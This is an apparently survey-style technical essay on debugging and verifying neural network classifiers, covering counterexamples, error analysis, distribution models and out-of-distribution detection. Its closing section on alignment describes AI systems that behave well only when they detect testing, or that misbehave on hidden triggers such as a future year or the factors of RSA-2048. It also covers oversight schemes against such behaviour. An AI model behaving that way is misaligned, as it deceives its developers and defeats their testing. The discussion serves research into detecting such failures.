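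After removing the invalid tests, an engineer has to decide which faults to fix first. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error as

sum of O(x) over all inputs x on which the network is wrong,

where O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. By this measure, a single image hardly matters, whether it is speckle or a perfectly realistic 7. What matters is the total probability of all the inputs that fail for the same reason. Suppose one digit in 500 is a 7 with a short top stroke, and the classifier misreads 30 per cent of them. This fault causes six errors in 10,000 digits. If the classifier makes 50 errors in 10,000 altogether, repairing the fault would remove about an eighth of them.

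### Finding a cause from many failures

An engineer cannot get these numbers from a single counterexample, and can rarely identify a cause from one. The 7 with the short stroke might also be faint, slanted and off-centre, and any of these features could explain the low confidence. With a larger set of failures, the engineer can look for features the failures share.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, built a system that adds counterexamples to the training data of a network that detects cars in pictures of roads. Their image generator places one to three cars on a road, using 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. Fourteen numbers describe each picture, including the positions of the cars, the brightness and the contrast. Because the generator sets the cars' positions, nobody has to label the pictures.

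The system treats a picture as a counterexample if the network's precision or recall on it is below 0.75. Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the network reports. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit that includes this method, shows a picture of two cars in which the network detected only one. If that detection was correct, the precision was 1 and the recall 0.5, so the picture was a counterexample, and anyone who looks at it can see that the network missed a car.

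Dreossi and colleagues collect such failures in an *error table*, which has one row for each counterexample and one column for each feature. The user can add features that the generator does not control directly, such as the colour of a car or the kind of surroundings. The system then analyses the table in two ways:

- For features with no natural order, such as the car model, it looks for combinations that often occur together.
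- For ordered features, such as brightness, it uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. If a feature varies widely among the failures, it probably matters little, because the network fails whatever its value. If a feature hardly varies, it may be a condition for the failure.

The aim is to give engineers feedback they can act on. For example, if they learn that the network misses white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads, they can collect pictures of white cars in forests.

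An error table can mislead because it contains only failures. Finding that 60 per cent of the failures show a forest means little if 60 per cent of all the tested pictures do too. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, avoided this problem by analysing successes as well. They wrote short programs that describe types of traffic scene, drew random scenes from them and rendered these with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The scenes' features included the weather, the time of day, and the model, colour, position and heading of the cars. After marking each of the object detector's results as correct or incorrect, they used decision trees and a related method to find short rules that distinguish the two groups.

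In one scenario, the detector failed on 34.7 per cent of the scenes. One rule selected scenes in which the other car was within about nine metres, lay on one side of a line across the game's map and met a condition on its model. The detector failed on 87.2 per cent of these scenes. Another rule used only the car's x coordinate to predict success. The detector was correct on 89.4 per cent of the scenes that satisfied this second rule, compared with 65.3 per cent of all scenes in the scenario.

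These percentages measure how well a rule predicts failure, but the rule may not identify the cause. A car's x coordinate cannot cause the failure directly, because the detector receives only the picture. The engineer can use the coordinate to decide which part of the map to inspect, and the cause might be a shadow there, a confusing background or the shape of the road. The engineer can test each possibility by changing that one feature in the scene program, rendering the scene again and checking whether the detector still fails.

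Kim and colleagues wrote their rules in terms of scene features because rules about pixels would be hard to interpret. Noise images have no features other than their pixels, so an engineer would learn very little from a table of errors on them. Realistic images do not necessarily come with named features either. A VAE picture has a code of unlabelled numbers, and changing one number may alter a digit's slant, thickness and shape at the same time. Somebody has to look at the pictures and write down what they show. This is possible for badly written sevens, but a simulator makes that work unnecessary.

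The pictures in these experiments did not have to be very realistic. Dreossi and colleagues pasted pictures of cars onto road backgrounds and scaled them to fit the perspective. The failures were useful for finding a pattern because there was a record of how each scene was built. An engineer who has a simulator may therefore gain more from searching its settings than from searching the codes of a VAE.

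Verifiers also have difficulty producing enough counterexamples to reveal a pattern, which may take dozens. Dreossi and colleagues used 500 in one analysis. A verifier stops at its first violation, so it needs a new query for each further counterexample. Each new query also has to exclude a region around every earlier counterexample, or the verifier may return almost the same picture again. A falsifier can produce a large set more easily because it can start each search from a different random code.

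### Retraining on counterexamples

Engineers most often repair a group of failures by adding examples of it to the training data. In the development process that Bensalem and colleagues propose, developers use failures this way, to create new data or to train the network further. Formal verification begins only when the other methods find no more errors, so most of the counterexamples used for repairs would come from falsifiers.

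Dreossi and colleagues add counterexamples to the training set, retrain the network and repeat until it is accurate enough. In their experiments, this worked better than traditional data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images, such as rotated or cropped versions. They suggest that counterexamples contain information the network has not yet learned, while altered copies may repeat what it has already learned. However, both the training and test images came from their generator, so the improvement could be smaller on photographs of real roads.

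Berend and colleagues come closer to comparing realistic failures with unrealistic ones, which that experiment does not do. They ran 451 experimental configurations with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. They separated errors inside the data distribution from errors outside it and examined how useful each kind was for retraining. Retraining that took the distribution into account outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5 per cent. With so many configurations, the typical gain may have been much smaller than this maximum. They were also trying to make the networks more robust, and a more robust network does not necessarily make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs.

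*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) describes real images as lying on a *manifold*, a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Its experiments confirmed that standard adversarial attacks, which change pixels, produce images off this surface. A second kind of attack stays on the surface, if necessary by using a generative model to approximate it, much as DFV does. Training on these on-manifold examples improved generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images from the data distribution.

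This result makes sense because on-manifold errors occur on images that could turn up in use, so correcting them should also prevent some of the mistakes that users would otherwise see. It is the best evidence that realistic counterexamples are useful for repairing networks. However, adversarial training keeps generating new examples while the network learns, whereas a verifier may supply only a handful. Adding ten images to MNIST's 60,000 training images would probably change very little, so an engineer would have to use the counterexamples as a guide for collecting or generating many similar images.

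The experiments with noise described earlier produced no comparable benefit. The MNIST classifier of Nguyen and colleagues could still be fooled after retraining on fooling images, and when Hein and colleagues trained on noise, the error rate on real digits rose slightly.

Realistic counterexamples can also make a network worse if their labels are wrong. If an engineer added the recognisable house numbers from Sinvad to the training data with their original label, 5, the network would learn to call them all fives, even though the people who examined these images judged that about 91 per cent of them show a different digit. With speckle, an engineer would at least know that no digit is the right label. Somebody has to check the labels of realistic images before retraining, which brings back some of the manual work that automatic generation was supposed to save.

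### How an experiment could test the debugging claim

To find out whether people debug better with realistic counterexamples, researchers would need networks whose faults they already know. Research on testing already uses networks with planted faults. *DANDI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kim and Yoo, presents a method for deciding which test inputs to examine first. It ranks inputs by how surprising they are compared with images from a diffusion model (a generative model that turns noise into an image step by step), which stand in for the training data. The resulting scores had a rank correlation with scores based on the training data of 0.852 for ImageNet and 0.881 for CIFAR-10. On deliberately altered networks, the method prioritised inputs as effectively as the training data did. This shows that a model of the data can help a tool order tests, but the experiment did not test whether people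 understood the faults.

An experiment with people could also start with planted faults. Researchers might train one classifier without any short-stroked sevens, another with some sevens labelled as ones, and a third with a mistake in the step that scales pixel values. They would give one group of engineers noise-like counterexamples, a second group confined counterexamples for the same classifiers and properties, and a third group real test images that the classifiers get wrong. The researchers could then compare how many engineers in each group identify the fault, how long they take, and how many errors the repaired classifiers make on new images.

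Testing several kinds of fault would be important, because realistic counterexamples may help more with some than with others. A gap in the training data should be much easier to recognise from a badly written 7 than from speckle. A mistake in scaling affects every image, so a realistic digit might offer little advantage for that fault.

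## What happens when the learned model of the data is wrong?

A confined search checks only the inputs that a distribution model accepts. If the model accepts unrealistic inputs, the verifier may return one as a counterexample, the kind of false alarm that confinement was meant to prevent. The model can also leave out real inputs, in which case the verifier misses any faults among them and may report a proof that covers less than the engineer believes.

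Both errors can occur with the toy network. The averaging autoencoder accepted the unrealistic point (0.5, 0.5), where the network violates y > −0.5. The generator with c = 2 produces only points between (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2), and the verifier proves the property for all of them. Suppose that one real input in a hundred is (0.3, 0.3). The network outputs −0.6 there, so it violates the property on 1 per cent of real inputs, even though the proof is correct for the points the generator produces.

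| | Effect on a proof | Effect on a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| The model admits unreal inputs | Harder to obtain, but still valid | May be a false alarm |
| The model leaves out real inputs | Does not cover them | Still genuine, but other faults stay hidden |

A generative model's *precision* is the share of its output that is realistic, and its *recall* is the share of real data that it can produce. Toledo and colleagues write that GANs generally have good precision and poor recall, while VAEs have the reverse, although some newer VAEs match well-tuned GANs on precision. Enlarging the admitted set usually raises recall but lowers precision. An engineer can therefore use a large set when trying to prove a property and a smaller one when looking for counterexamples.

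### Why a solver finds the model's mistakes

Researchers usually test a detector of unreal inputs on a fixed sample and report how many it catches, but a solver searches for a single input that gets past it. With the autoencoder filter of Xie and colleagues, the solver adjusts the pixels until the image passes the filter and violates the property.

Even a very low error rate gives little protection against such a search. With 256 brightness levels, there are about 10⁴⁷² possible images of 14 by 14 pixels. If the filter wrongly admitted only one image in a trillion, about 10⁴⁶⁰ unreal images would still pass. Nobody would find one by testing random images, but the solver can correctly return any of them that breaks the property.

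False alarms also make up a larger share of the errors as the classifier improves. In the earlier example with GAN digits, bad pictures caused about two thirds of the errors of a classifier that misread 1 per cent of the recognisable digits. If it misread only 0.1 per cent of them, bad pictures would cause about 95 per cent of the errors. If it satisfied the property on every real image, every counterexample would result from a mistake in the distribution model.

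### Autoencoders can rebuild images unlike their training data

An autoencoder filter relies on the assumption that unreal inputs are hard to rebuild. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this can fail even far from the training data. Their proof starts with a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLUs. Let V be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. The autoencoder encodes an input x as xV and rebuilds it as xVVᵀ. For any code c, the input a = cVᵀ then gives

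aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The autoencoder rebuilds a perfectly, and a can be arbitrarily far from the data because c can be arbitrarily large. For example, the averaging autoencoder for the toy network rebuilds (0.1, 0.1) and (100, 100) equally well.

ReLU autoencoders can behave in the same way at the edge of the data. Beyond some point, no more neurons switch on or off as the input moves further out, so the network is linear there. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on points in a plane and found areas well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Networks with sigmoids were less prone to this but could still reconstruct points between two clusters too well. Many verifiers need ReLUs or other piecewise linear functions, so a filter built for them is likely to use the more vulnerable kind of network.

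Pixel limits prevent an image from being arbitrarily far from the training data, but Bouman and Heskes found failures within those limits too. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes into images and passed each image through the autoencoder. One image shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction loss was 0.014, while the lowest loss for any training digit was 8.47. In a second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits had a loss of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the real digits.

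The comparison somewhat favours the decoded images, because the decoder can reproduce almost no real digit exactly. However, a filter favours decoded images in the same way, and a solver can search for them as Bouman and Heskes did. The problem also varied with the digits, the random starting weights and the stage of training, so checking one autoencoder does not rule out the problem in another trained later.

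A short code prevents a different failure, in which an autoencoder with too much capacity learns to copy any input, but the two-number code shows that a short code is not enough. Lowering ε doesn't solve the problem either, because an image that the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly passes at any ε. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

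### Generative models can rate foreign images as more likely

A density level set avoids reconstruction error but depends on the model giving unreal images a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) drew attention to a failure of this assumption, in which models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10 itself. Other groups have reproduced the finding many times, according to *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026).

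Bomatter and colleagues found the same with a modern flow. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random foreign image as more abnormal than a random image from the training distribution. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.105, so a density level set holding 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images would also hold at least 88 per cent of the house numbers. A flow trained on house numbers, however, detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.980.

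Likelihood did much better on noise. When Bomatter and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images, it detected added speckle almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but scored only 0.20 on blurred images and 0.19 on images with reduced contrast. Simple images with plain backgrounds had the highest likelihoods. A density level set may therefore exclude the noise-like images that unrestricted searches return but admit blurred, faint or nearly blank ones. Faint images are also among those most likely to violate the confidence property. VeriFlow uses a different kind of flow and mostly simpler images, and nobody has measured how many of its counterexamples are blurred, faint or nearly blank.

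Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is the difference, described earlier, between high-density inputs and typical ones. Another is that the models fit the data badly. A third is that the likelihood depends mostly on fine detail common to many kinds of image, whatever the image shows.

A better fit may not help. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that p(x), the density of x in the training distribution, differs from the probability that x came from somewhere else. The second quantity depends on the ratio

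p(x | other source) / p(x),

and a model of the training data contains no information about the numerator. They illustrate this with real data from a Gaussian centred on 0 and foreign data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the real data uses the centre 0 and ranks a foreign point as less likely than a real one in 85.5 per cent of pairs. A model centred absurdly far to the left fits the real data terribly but ranks 92.1 per cent of pairs correctly, because it treats every point further to the right as more abnormal.

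Li and colleagues also trained flows of several sizes on celebrity photographs. The flows that fitted these photographs better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that VeriFlow achieved higher likelihoods than MACow, an earlier flow, on all 13 data sets they tried. Those likelihoods are evidence that VeriFlow fits the data better, but a better fit doesn't show that its level sets admit fewer unreal images.

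Bomatter and colleagues propose a detector that runs an image backwards through the flow and tests whether the numbers in the code look like independent draws from a bell curve, instead of using the image's likelihood. This raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.946, although for celebrity faces it reached only 0.671. The test involves logarithms and other curved functions, so a solver for linear arithmetic could not include it exactly, but an engineer could apply it to each counterexample after the search. A version adapted to VeriFlow should catch the corner codes described earlier, in which one number is large and all the others are zero.

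### How VeriFlow's flow performed in its own tests

Abu Zaid and colleagues consider it necessary to test the flow before using it in verification. They run real images backwards through it and compare the resulting codes with the base distribution. If the flow is right, the two should match. They test the lengths and directions of the codes separately.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how closely the L1 norms of the real codes match the base distribution. It is the largest difference, over all radii r, between the share of real codes with a norm below r and the share that the base distribution predicts. For the digit 0 it was 0.0375, or 3.75 percentage points. The p-value was 0.152, so a perfect flow would produce a difference at least this large in about 15 per cent of samples. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore found no significant evidence of a mismatch. The other digits gave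 similar results, though not all of them passed the test.

The two published figures are consistent with a sample of roughly 900 images. With that many images, the test detects only differences above about 4.5 percentage points, so a pass does not prove that the norms match.

**Signs.** In the base distribution, the density of a code depends only on its norm, so each of its 784 numbers should be positive half the time. Abu Zaid and colleagues check this for each number with a binomial test. Because some of so many tests would fail by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, they apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and require p to exceed 0.05 / (2 × 784), or about 0.00003. Even with this lenient threshold, only about half of the numbers passed. If the sample was again about 900 images, each number that failed had the same sign in at least 57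 per cent of them.

**Proportions.** The last test ignores signs and length. It divides the absolute values in each code by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and checks whether the results are spread evenly over all possible proportions. It does this with the *energy distance*, which for two groups of points X and Y is

2 × (average distance between X and Y) − (average distance within X) − (average distance within Y).

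This is zero only if both groups have the same distribution. The flow failed so clearly that the computed p-value was 0.

Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the level sets contain the corresponding real data very well but probably also contain some out-of-distribution data. The second conclusion follows from the failed tests, because the L1 ball extends in any directions that real codes avoid, and the images there resemble nothing in the data set.

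The first part needs more than matching norms. Suppose that 90 per cent of the real codes lie on one side of the centre and 10 per cent on the other, with the correct norms on both sides. The ball for q = 0.5 then holds half of the real codes, made up of 45 per cent of all codes from the crowded side and 5 per cent from the sparse side. The densest half of the real distribution would extend further on the crowded side and less far on the sparse one. The ball therefore holds the right share of the data but leaves out some common images and includes rarer ones instead.

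### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If the norms differ moderately, with a p-value between 0.0001 and 0.05, Abu Zaid and colleagues suggest recalibrating the radius on images that the flow did not see in training. With 1,000 such images and q = 0.9, the engineer runs each image backwards through the flow to get its code, then sets the radius just above the 900th smallest norm. If the original ball held only 870 of the images, the new radius is larger. A successful proof then covers 900 of the images and every other image in the ball, whereas an ordinary test would cover only the 900. The true share of the data in the ball is also usually within about two percentage points of 90 per cent.

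Recalibration changes the size of the ball but not its shape. Directions without real codes stay in the set, and a larger radius adds more images from them. The share of real images that a set contains also doesn't measure how many unreal images it contains. The set of all possible images contains 100 per cent of any sample of real images, but it also contains speckle. Similarly, calibrating the detector of Bomatter and colleagues on real images controls how many real images it rejects, but a poor flow can still cause it to accept more unreal ones.

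An engineer would have to look at images from the ball to estimate how many unreal ones it contains. Random samples help, but they mostly miss the extreme codes that a solver may return, so the engineer should also look at counterexamples.

### Real inputs that the model leaves out

The 10 per cent of images outside a recalibrated ball are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose that 1 per cent of sevens have a bar through the stem. A level set for q = 0.99 could leave out all of them and still contain exactly the intended share of the data. The classifier could then satisfy the property throughout the set and fail on every barred seven. The classifier is also most likely to fail on rare kinds of image, because it was trained on few examples of them.

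A GAN can also leave out a whole kind of image, or *mode*, because its generator can fool the discriminator without ever producing, say, a seven with a bar through it. Poor recall of this sort might explain why the GAN led to fewer violations than the VAE in the drone experiment.

An engineer can check for gaps that somebody has thought of. If the held-out images are labelled by handwriting style, the engineer can count how many barred sevens lie in the level set, instead of relying on the share of all held-out images that do. For a VAE or GAN, the engineer can search, for each barred seven, for a code that closely reproduces it.

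A gap in the training data is harder to notice. If the data contains no barred sevens, the classifier may misread them, and a distribution model trained on the same data will probably classify them as outside the distribution. The verifier then reports a proof because neither network was trained on the images that the classifier misreads. Recalibrating on held-out images from the same collection doesn't reveal the problem, since they lack barred sevens too.

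Xie and colleagues say it is crucial to train a specification network on a different data set from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture. A second data set helps only if it covers what the first one lacks. It may also contain images that the classifier was never meant to handle, such as digits from another kind of scanner, which could cause new false alarms. In the clothing experiments, the classifier and the VAEs were all trained on FashionMNIST, so any gap in that data set affected all of them.

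### When people disagree about the right answer

Even a perfect model of the data distribution would include some images with no single correct label. Xie and colleagues describe their confidence property as requiring the network to classify any input that follows the data distribution correctly and with high confidence. A real digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 follows the distribution, but high confidence in either answer would be a mistake.

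Such images are common in ordinary data. Many photographs in ImageNet show objects from more than one class, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them. The five networks they examined were rightly less certain about these photographs than about others. But measures of this uncertainty did a poor job of separating these photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An engineer therefore can't reliably tell from a classifier's low confidence whether a counterexample is ambiguous or out-of-distribution.

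When a generator is trained on several classes, some properties will inevitably have ambiguous counterexamples. A straight line from the code of a clear 4 to the code of a clear 9 gradually turns one digit into the other, as with the blended images that violate strict robustness. The line stays within the region that the verifier searches, because boxes and balls are convex. At the point where the classifier's answer changes, its two highest scores are equal, so any property that requires the winning digit to lead by a margin fails there, however good the classifier is.

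Training a separate flow for each digit, as Abu Zaid and colleagues do, should remove most of these blends. A flow trained on sevens can still produce a seven that looks like a 1, because some people write sevens that way. Restricting the search to images to which the flow assigns higher density may exclude such cases, but it also excludes clear sevens in unusual handwriting, which are among the most useful tests.

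An engineer can settle such cases by showing the counterexample to several people, as with the badly written 7. The solver cannot distinguish them, because neither the property nor the distribution model contains information about whether people would agree.

### What a proof guarantees

The guarantee from a confined proof has this form:

*If the proof is correct, the network satisfies the property on every input that the distribution model admits, and it violates the property on a randomly drawn real input with probability at most 1 − s, where s is the probability that the model admits such an input.*

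All the uncertainty about the distribution model is in s. For an autoencoder filter, an engineer can estimate s as the share of held-out images that pass. For VeriFlow, s is close to q after recalibration. Both estimates assume that the held-out images come from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use. If a bank buys a new scanner or customers start to write differently, s can fall even though the network and the proof haven't changed.

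A generator with a short code can reproduce hardly any real image exactly, so s is practically zero. The proofs that Toledo and colleagues obtained with a two-number code therefore give no useful bound for real photographs of clothing. A stronger property that also covers every image within ε of a generated one would help. Then s would be the probability that a real image lies within ε of a generated one, and an engineer could estimate it by taking held-out images and searching for a code that reproduces each one to within ε.

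## When is a noise-like counterexample worth having?

Toledo and colleagues see little value in noise-like counterexamples, because they regard a classifier's behaviour on such inputs as undefined and any faults found there as false reports. They borrow this view from software testing, where engineers often model a program's environment and look only for failures that the environment can cause.

The argument holds as long as the network receives only inputs from the data distribution. That depends on the camera, the scanner and the people who send images, and training a model on past data does not guarantee that they will keep supplying only such inputs.

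Hein and colleagues also disagree that the right behaviour is undefined. They say any classifier should, at a minimum, have low confidence far from its training data, because a car could then rely on another sensor and a diagnostic system could ask a doctor to check the image. A classifier can respond correctly to speckle, which has no correct digit, by giving every digit low confidence.

They prove that one type of classifier meets this requirement. A *radial basis function network* scores an input x for class k by its distance from each training point xₗ:

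fₖ(x) = sum over l of αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Far from every training point, all the terms are close to zero. The scores are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. The probabilities are within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

where α is the largest total difference in weights between two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.2 is enough to keep every probability between 9 and 11 per cent. Ordinary ReLU networks offer no such guarantee.

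### Faults, attacks and new surroundings

In the drone experiment, unrestricted search found violations of all ten steering properties in images that looked like static. A camera with a loose cable might produce static, but practically never the same image, because there are about 10⁹⁶³³⁰ possible 200-by-200 images with 256 grey levels. The engineer therefore needs to know how often static makes the drone turn sharply, which a single counterexample cannot show. Simulating 10,000 faulty frames would give a good estimate. If none caused a violation, the true rate would very probably be below 0.03 per cent.

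Some faults are also easy to define. A covered lens makes every pixel black, and a dead column fixes 200 pixels at one value. An engineer can write either fault as a precondition, which nobody can do for the set of images that show a handwritten seven.

An attacker needs only one violating image, however improbable it is under the data distribution. If a website passes any uploaded file to a classifier, an attacker could attack it by uploading a noise-like counterexample. Such a counterexample matters less if a person looks at each image, or if the attacker has to show it to a camera that blurs fine speckle.

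Fog or a new scanner can produce structured images that an older distribution model may exclude. An unrestricted search includes these images, but if the property also fails on noise, the verifier may return a noise image, which does not show whether the property fails in fog. An unrestricted proof is more useful here than a counterexample because it remains valid when the inputs change. A proof confined to the older distribution model may cover a smaller share of the new inputs.

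### Reading a noise-like counterexample

Take again the property that a digit classifier must have a confidence above 15 whenever it chooses 7. Suppose that a verifier returns two speckle images with these scores:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Score for each other digit | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence | 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 | 12 − 1.8 = 10.2 |
| Softmax probability of 7 | 45% | 99.96% |

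Both images violate the property. If the system rejects any image with a softmax probability below 90 per cent, it handles image A well, and the property is at fault for requiring high confidence on speckle. Image B passes the threshold, so it shows that the network can assign a probability close to 1 without any evidence. If the system has no way to reject an image, it reports a 7 in both cases, and the engineer has found that it needs one.

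The engineer could correct the property by requiring that every image classified as a 7 either be rejected or have a confidence above 15. If the system rejects exactly those images with a confidence of 15 or less, the property holds for every possible network, so proving it is useless. With the 90 per cent softmax threshold instead, image A satisfies the new property and image B still violates it. A system that rejects everything would also satisfy the property, so the engineer must check separately how many real digits the system rejects.

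### Training for low confidence

The training method of Hein and colleagues addresses the fault in image B. Let pₖ(x) be the softmax probability of class k, and y the correct class of a real image x. In its simpler form, the method minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over real images + λ · average of log(maxₖ pₖ(z)) over noise images z.

The first part is the usual training objective. The second part is lowest when all ten classes have a probability of 0.1. They set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise. Half of the noise images were real images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half were generated at random. They then blurred all the noise images and restored the contrast, which gave the noise some larger patches.

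This was not enough, because the trained networks were still highly confident on images close to the noise. The stronger version searches near each noise image and trains on the image it finds that makes the network most confident. It produced the MNIST classifier described earlier, which had the lowest possible average confidence on noise but made 15 more errors on 10,000 real digits than a classifier with ordinary training. Hein and colleagues consider the two classifiers' performance similar, while *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the method as lowering accuracy.

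A search can miss the most confident image in a neighbourhood. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore used interval arithmetic to compute an upper limit on the confidence, and trained the network to lower that limit. To see how intervals can provide one, suppose they show that the score of each other class j is never less than class k's score plus lⱼ. The softmax probability of class k is then at most

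1 / (1 + sum over j of exp(lⱼ)).

If none of the other nine classes can score more than 1 lower, every lⱼ is −1 and the limit on confidence is 23 per cent. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained useful limits without much loss of accuracy, even for kinds of foreign image that they had not used in training.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents a method with similar guarantees that aims to fully preserve performance on real data. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), however, certified methods still could not compete with adversarially trained ones against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

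All these certificates are local, since each covers only the neighbourhood of one foreign image. A global search could help by finding noise far from any image used in training. The engineer could then test and train the network there.

### Rejecting inputs

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the simplest rejection rule, which rejects an input during use if the network's confidence is below a threshold. Hein and colleagues object that this rule cannot catch inputs on which a ReLU network is highly confident, and they prove that such inputs exist far from the data. A threshold is therefore more useful after the network has been trained to have low confidence on inputs like these. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with an added class for fooling images and found that this was not a reliable alternative.

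Research from 2025 and 2026 has not solved the problem. The results of Li and colleagues imply that a confidence threshold that rejects foreign images will also reject many ambiguous real ones. A separate detector does not rely on the classifier's confidence, but the one that Bomatter and colleagues proposed works better on some kinds of foreign image than on others.

### Searching the tail on purpose

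A verifier can also look for overconfidence on strange inputs without searching all possible noise. Abu Zaid and colleagues propose using VeriFlow to search the low-density tail of the data distribution and require the classifier to have low confidence there. They argue that as inputs move away from the data, a well-calibrated classifier should approach the answer it would give with no evidence, such as equal probabilities for all classes.

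With a Laplacian base distribution and 100-number codes, the 9 per cent tail is the region where the code's L1 norm lies between about 113 and 125. It has an outer limit because the solver requires a bounded region. The region excludes typical digits, and it also excludes speckle if the flow gives speckle a low enough density.

The inner limit complicates the query. The extra variables tᵢ that describe an L1 ball only have to be at least as large as the absolute values of the zᵢ, so if their sum had to *exceed* 113, the solver could make the tᵢ large and leave every zᵢ at 0. The inner limit therefore requires the exact absolute value, |zᵢ| = ReLU(zᵢ) + ReLU(−zᵢ). For 100 numbers this adds 200 ReLUs to the search.

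The region also starts too close to the data for its purpose. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so if the flow fits the data, about 540 training zeros lie in the 9 per cent tail. For a classifier trained on those zeros, high confidence on similar ones is reasonable. An engineer who wants to test how the classifier behaves away from its training data could start the region outside the densest 99.99 per cent, where fewer than one of the 6,000 images should fall, and choose a new outer limit. The engineer could then require high confidence in the centre and low confidence in the far tail, with no requirement in between.

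The tail test described earlier returned atypical digits with high confidence, although its formula may have selected the centre of the distribution instead of the tail. A version that correctly selects the tail would be a good compromise for an engineer who expects unusual handwriting but not noise. It would still depend on the flow, and the solver could still return extreme codes.

### Rare failures and AI alignment

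Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, have another reason to search beyond familiar inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts the researcher Paul Christiano's goal that a system should perform well on average and *always* behave acceptably. An honest mistake is acceptable, but deceiving the developers might not be.

Ordinary testing gives weak support for "always". Suppose a system behaves acceptably in n independent tests and then handles m similar inputs in use. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in use is

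m / (n + m + 1).

After a million successful tests, the formula gives about 1 per cent for 10,000 uses and 91 per cent for ten million. It also assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. A system that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as tests would break that assumption. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

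*Adversarial training* is a way to look for such failures and train the model to avoid them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* applied it to a classifier that filters out text describing injuries, using a tool that helped people write examples the classifier would miss. But some inputs that cause failures are practically impossible to write. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's example of a system that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when the post appeared. Testers would have to factor the number to write such an input, but the system can recognize one just by multiplying the factors it contains.

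Restricting the search to past data would remove noise-like inputs, but it would also exclude this trigger. An unrestricted search would include the trigger, but a constraint solver would have to factor the number to find it, which is impractical. If the system also failed on meaningless text, the solver would be far more likely to return that text instead.

Christiano's proposal is to let the adversary *describe* an input without producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The post calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. It plays the same role as a precondition, since it picks out a set of inputs. An overseer then estimates

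P(input fits the description) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that it fits).

If the first probability is 1 in 1,000 and the second is 0.9, the risk is their product, 0.0009. Weighting by the first probability means that inputs that will almost never occur count little against the system.

The second probability is the difficult one, because the overseer cannot run the system on an example. The post assumes the overseer is a strengthened version of the system, with tools for inspecting the system's internal workings. If the system is deceptive, its strengthened version may be too. The post sets out conditions under which the scheme would work but does not test it.

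### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a smaller, testable problem. They estimate how often a small language model outputs a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) on inputs drawn from a given distribution, when that output is too rare to find by random sampling in practice. The probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

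One approach, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that trigger the output and corrects for how much more often the search produces them. If an input normally occurs once in a billion draws and the search produces it in half of its draws, each find counts as 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the average over all draws is 10⁻⁹, the input's normal frequency. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this search often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero.

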